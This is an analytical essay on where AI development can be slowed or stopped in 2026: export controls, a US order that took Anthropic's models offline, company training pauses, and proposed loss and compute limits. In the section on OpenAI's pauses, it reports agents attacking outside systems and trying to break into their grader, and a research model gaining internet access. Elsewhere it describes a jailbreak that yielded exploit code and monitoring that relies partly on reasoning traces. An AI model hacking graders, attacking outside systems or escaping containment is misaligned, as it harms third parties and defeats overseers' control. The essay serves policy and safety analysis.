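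Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that uses its models to find software flaws, shows how large the backlog can become. By mid-2026 it had reported more than 23,000 findings, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published CVE entries, a number that had risen to 442 by 9 November. Entries are an imperfect measure of repairs, since some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without requesting an entry. Even so, checking and repair look like the reverse salient here, and better models widened the gap by speeding up discovery, which was already ahead.

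The harm has grown much less than the number of flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the same period of the two previous years. The share of flaws that attackers exploit fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. Google's narrower count is more worrying. Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

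With so many new entries, organisations can't treat every serious-looking flaw as urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises them to consider which flaws attackers are using, which of their own systems are exposed and what a breach would cost. They may have little time to decide. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to compare programs before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw and let them attack systems that have not yet installed the patch.

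## Where AI development can be slowed or steered

London's local authorities held up a unified electricity supply for about twenty years because each could refuse it within its own borders. Each held a control point, a place where one actor can slow, stop or redirect the rest of a system. AI development has several control points, and some of the people who hold them can act much faster than others.

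| Control point | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it misses | Would it work during an abrupt jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | US Commerce Department and allied governments | Over years, because installed chips keep working | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, better algorithms | It could not stop the jump, but it would limit how many copies of a new model a rival could run |
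| Site and power permits | Local governments, utilities, state regulators | Months to years | Existing data centres, sites elsewhere | No |
| Cloud access | Cloud companies, and governments that can give them orders | Hours | Developers with their own data centres, downloaded models | Yes, if somebody notices the jump and the model runs on rented chips |
| Model release | The developer and, since June 2026, the US government | Hours | Use inside the developer, rival models | It would delay the effects on society but not the gain in capability |
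| Training runs | The developer | Seconds to about an hour after an alarm | Gains from better methods, other developers | Yes, if monitoring picks up the jump |
| Internal use | The developer | At once | Other developers | Yes, but outsiders would have to trust the developer |

Developers hold the fastest controls over AI development, but they lose money and position by using them. Most government controls are slower. The main exception so far is an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026.

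### Chip exports and China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The US government has since revised several times which chips it allows, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers.

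Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that gap equals nearly three years of growth. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Chips are therefore the lagging part of the Chinese system, whereas American developers have also been waiting for grid connections.

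Comparing two sites gives only a rough comparison of two countries, and export controls may not explain the whole gap. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the US government allowed. But the controls probably still made a significant difference, since they cover both the chips and the machines that China would need to make its own.

The gap in capability is much smaller. Leading Chinese models have matched American scores on the Epoch index one to seven months later. One reason, besides distillation, is that training a single good model takes a small part of a large developer's chips. Even 7% of OpenAI's capacity would be about 120,000 H100s, nearly four times as many as a three-month run of 10^26 operations needs. A chip shortage should matter more for work that needs many chips at once, such as serving hundreds of millions of customers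 or running thousands of AI researchers. Chip controls may therefore restrain China more in a takeoff driven by automated research than they have so far.

The controls have also led to more work on the lagging part, as Hughes would have expected. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

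Some chips get through despite the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a sixth of what the run above would need. Nobody knows how many other shipments went unnoticed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres outside China, without the hardware crossing the border.

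Open-weight models also weaken control, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, nobody can recall the copies. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a congressional report that found Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models. The chairmen warned that removing such models later would take years. If Washington withholds an American model, a customer can often switch to a Chinese one that is a few months behind, so controlling American releases delays access to a given level of capability by roughly that long.

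### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reported this to the White House.

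*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm that Friday. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if they were in the United States, as some of Anthropic's own employees were. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Reuters reports that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models stayed available.

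The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never written one this broad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

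Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also held in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter applied to every foreigner, although the rule on military intelligence names particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

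The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told Anthropic that it was the jailbreak. The company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, and had called for such a power two days earlier. But it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

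Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, and thought a company that called its product a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it eventually.

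On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5 only. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rate how serious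 a jailbreak is, based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Those models included Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it because the models were available to anyone. If the result is right, the order stopped people from using Fable 5 for everything else without reducing this particular danger.

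The episode did show that a government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model within hours, without a new law. It also influenced at least one other company. On the day Lutnick made his exemptions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 (named in Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*) first to a small group of partners at the government's request. But the order controlled only access. It did not forbid Anthropic to train a successor, so it did nothing to prevent a jump in capability.

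### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first stop came after a swarm of its agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. OpenAI then concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

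In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and safety tests went ahead. Many other Astra jobs also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

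OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It also depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

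Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company kept to the safeguards in its risk report.

The second stop was shorter but broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed: frontier training now has no live internet connection, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

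Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for almost any jump in capability, but that time is counted from when somebody gives the order. Recognising that something is wrong takes longer. The August alarms monitor for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour, so they could miss a model that becomes much more capable during training without doing any of these.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment methods. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved the start from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, but smaller research projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

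*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay matters much less. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the later training run starts with better ones. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can lose its lead in six weeks without much change in when AI becomes dangerous.

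### Pachocki's proposed limit

In November 2026, Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss. No developer would cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI, for instance by finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. The essay also includes OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5.

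Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which is like choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is about 2, though he does not know which ones.

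Loss is useful for this purpose because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do. Unlike a limit on compute, it accounts for better methods as well as bigger training runs.

But progress towards the limit could be fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but only seven weeks at the later one. Seven weeks would leave the industry little time to agree on whether its safety methods are ready.

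Companies also cannot yet compare their loss figures, because they split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 117 on a passage, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 195, the first reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second reports 0.60. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text more finely than OpenAI, so a limit based on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. It seems an outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

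Cheating on a perplexity limit is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be very capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might not catch an unusual choice of training data with a similar, milder effect. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic likewise warned that a company could make its loss look worse while barely harming the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

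### Gains after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. He used OpenAI's losses and scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
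| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. At the rate Anthropic's models were improving before Claude Mythos Preview, a gain of that size would take more than a year and a half. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

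The longer record supports him. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If developers had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, they could still have built most of the reasoning models that followed. But OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrain developers more now than it would have in 2023.

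Legal thresholds based on training compute can also miss increases in capability. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by moving training to a later stage. But it does not count the compute a model uses to answer, better tools, or running many copies together, all of which can help a finished model achieve more. Better algorithms also reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations this year could be matched next year with 1.7 × 10^25. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were already under 10^26.

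Kaplan also thought a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated task environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

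He proposes instead to track three measures together: capability after all training is finished, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. This would catch o3, but it brings back the weaknesses of benchmark scores, including the lack of equal units. Also, a company could measure the finished model only after building it.

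The two proposals are closer than the argument over them suggests. Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he listed gains outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea. Larsen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a loss limit would be incomplete but useful. They are less optimistic about how much it would achieve, because they think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

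### How a limit can store up a jump

An agreed limit on pretraining holds back one part of the system while the others keep improving, which makes that part a reverse salient. Lifting the limit would then correct that lag suddenly.

Suppose developers agree not to make pretraining runs stronger for a year, while algorithms improve sixfold and chip supply grows 2.5-fold. The first run after the agreement ends could use all of those gains at once, the equivalent of fifteen times as much compute. This would only catch up with the trend from before the agreement, so it would not be a discontinuity relative to that trend. But people who had spent a year adapting to slower progress would see most of a year's gains in pretraining arrive in one model. If one company broke the agreement, or a spy stole the unused methods, a single developer could make the jump alone.

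Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang and found that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They do not think an overhang rules out a limit. Delay still gives people more time, and an overhang does net harm only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. Developers could also raise the limit in small steps, which would prevent a sudden jump. Pachocki's version would leave a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because reinforcement learning would continue.

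### Waiting periods and research compute

Amodei's proposals cover internal use, which a release order does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), written in September, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company and common limits among developers in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to reach agreement with China. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation that would, among other things, let the government block both releases and internal training.

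The most specific idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland projects that if a leading developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the projected delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

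Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the delay Anthropic offers hopelessly small. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and dangerous capability, so a 14-day wait for each would total twelve weeks.

A waiting period suits an abrupt takeoff in one way, because it runs on calendar time and so takes up a larger share of each cycle as research speeds up. In the accelerating run described in the section on AI research, a 14-day wait is 8% of the time taken by the first doubling of efficiency and more than a quarter of the time taken by the tenth. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than the entire tenth doubling. But the company has the better model ready throughout the wait, and could start using it within hours if it thought a competitor was cheating.

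Another approach is to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI, but it is hard to define which work counts. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes including doubtful cases and ignoring work that uses little compute. It aims for a rule that still works when companies relabel their projects and that leaves room for safety research. Compute is a scarce input at every stage of training, so a cap on it would cover all of them, which a limit on loss cannot do. But the government or an auditor would need to see how each company divides its chips, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of this during METR's visit.

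Amodei rejects stopping AI development entirely as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. If that is right, no control point inside the United States is enough by itself. OpenAI has called for compatible international rules on when and how development should slow or stop, but its own proposals, like Anthropic's, begin with voluntary agreements among companies.

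### A test of momentum

The stoppages of 2026 allow a rough test of whether AI development has momentum in Hughes's sense.

| Episode | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | Public release of a Mythos-class model | Nine weeks | Use by selected partners and by staff |
| US order, June | All customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days, or 14 for some partners | Sales of older models |
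| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and safety tests |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of released models |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

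In every case, a company or government could easily halt a particular activity at short notice, and neither the chips nor the contracts prevented it. People treated each stop as temporary from the beginning and tied it to something they could fix, which is what looks like momentum. During the June order, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible. Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, two months after the order ended.

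None of the stops visibly changed the trend in capability, but they were too short for this to mean much. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so losing 25 days would lower it by about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Work that continued during the pauses would have made up some of that loss.

People most often gave competition as their reason for carrying on. Pachocki wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others, though he added that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competition differs from the momentum that Hughes found at BASF, which came from the company's wish to keep its own plant and staff busy. Competitive pressure comes from outside a company, and an agreement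 that bound every rival would remove it.

The older kind of momentum would matter more in a long stop. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in computing and other commitments due within a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks, and it must pay much of that even if it trains nothing. During a six-week delay, it can use the chips for customers and smaller experiments. In a pause of a year or two, with no new models to sell, it would have to renegotiate those contracts or find the money elsewhere. No developer or government has yet tried a stop long enough to show whether such commitments would force it to end.
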